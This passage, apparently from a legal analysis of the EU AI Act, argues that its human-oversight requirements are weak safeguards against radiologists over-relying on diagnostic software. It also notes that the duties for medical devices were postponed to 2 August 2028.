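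Awareness is a low standard, since neither general warnings nor knowing that an aid was imperfect prevented over-reliance in the experiments. A maker might satisfy this part of the article with a warning and some training, without showing that radiologists catch the software's mistakes. Being able to override the software also helps radiologists little if they have not noticed that it is wrong.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products of this kind. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 August 2028.
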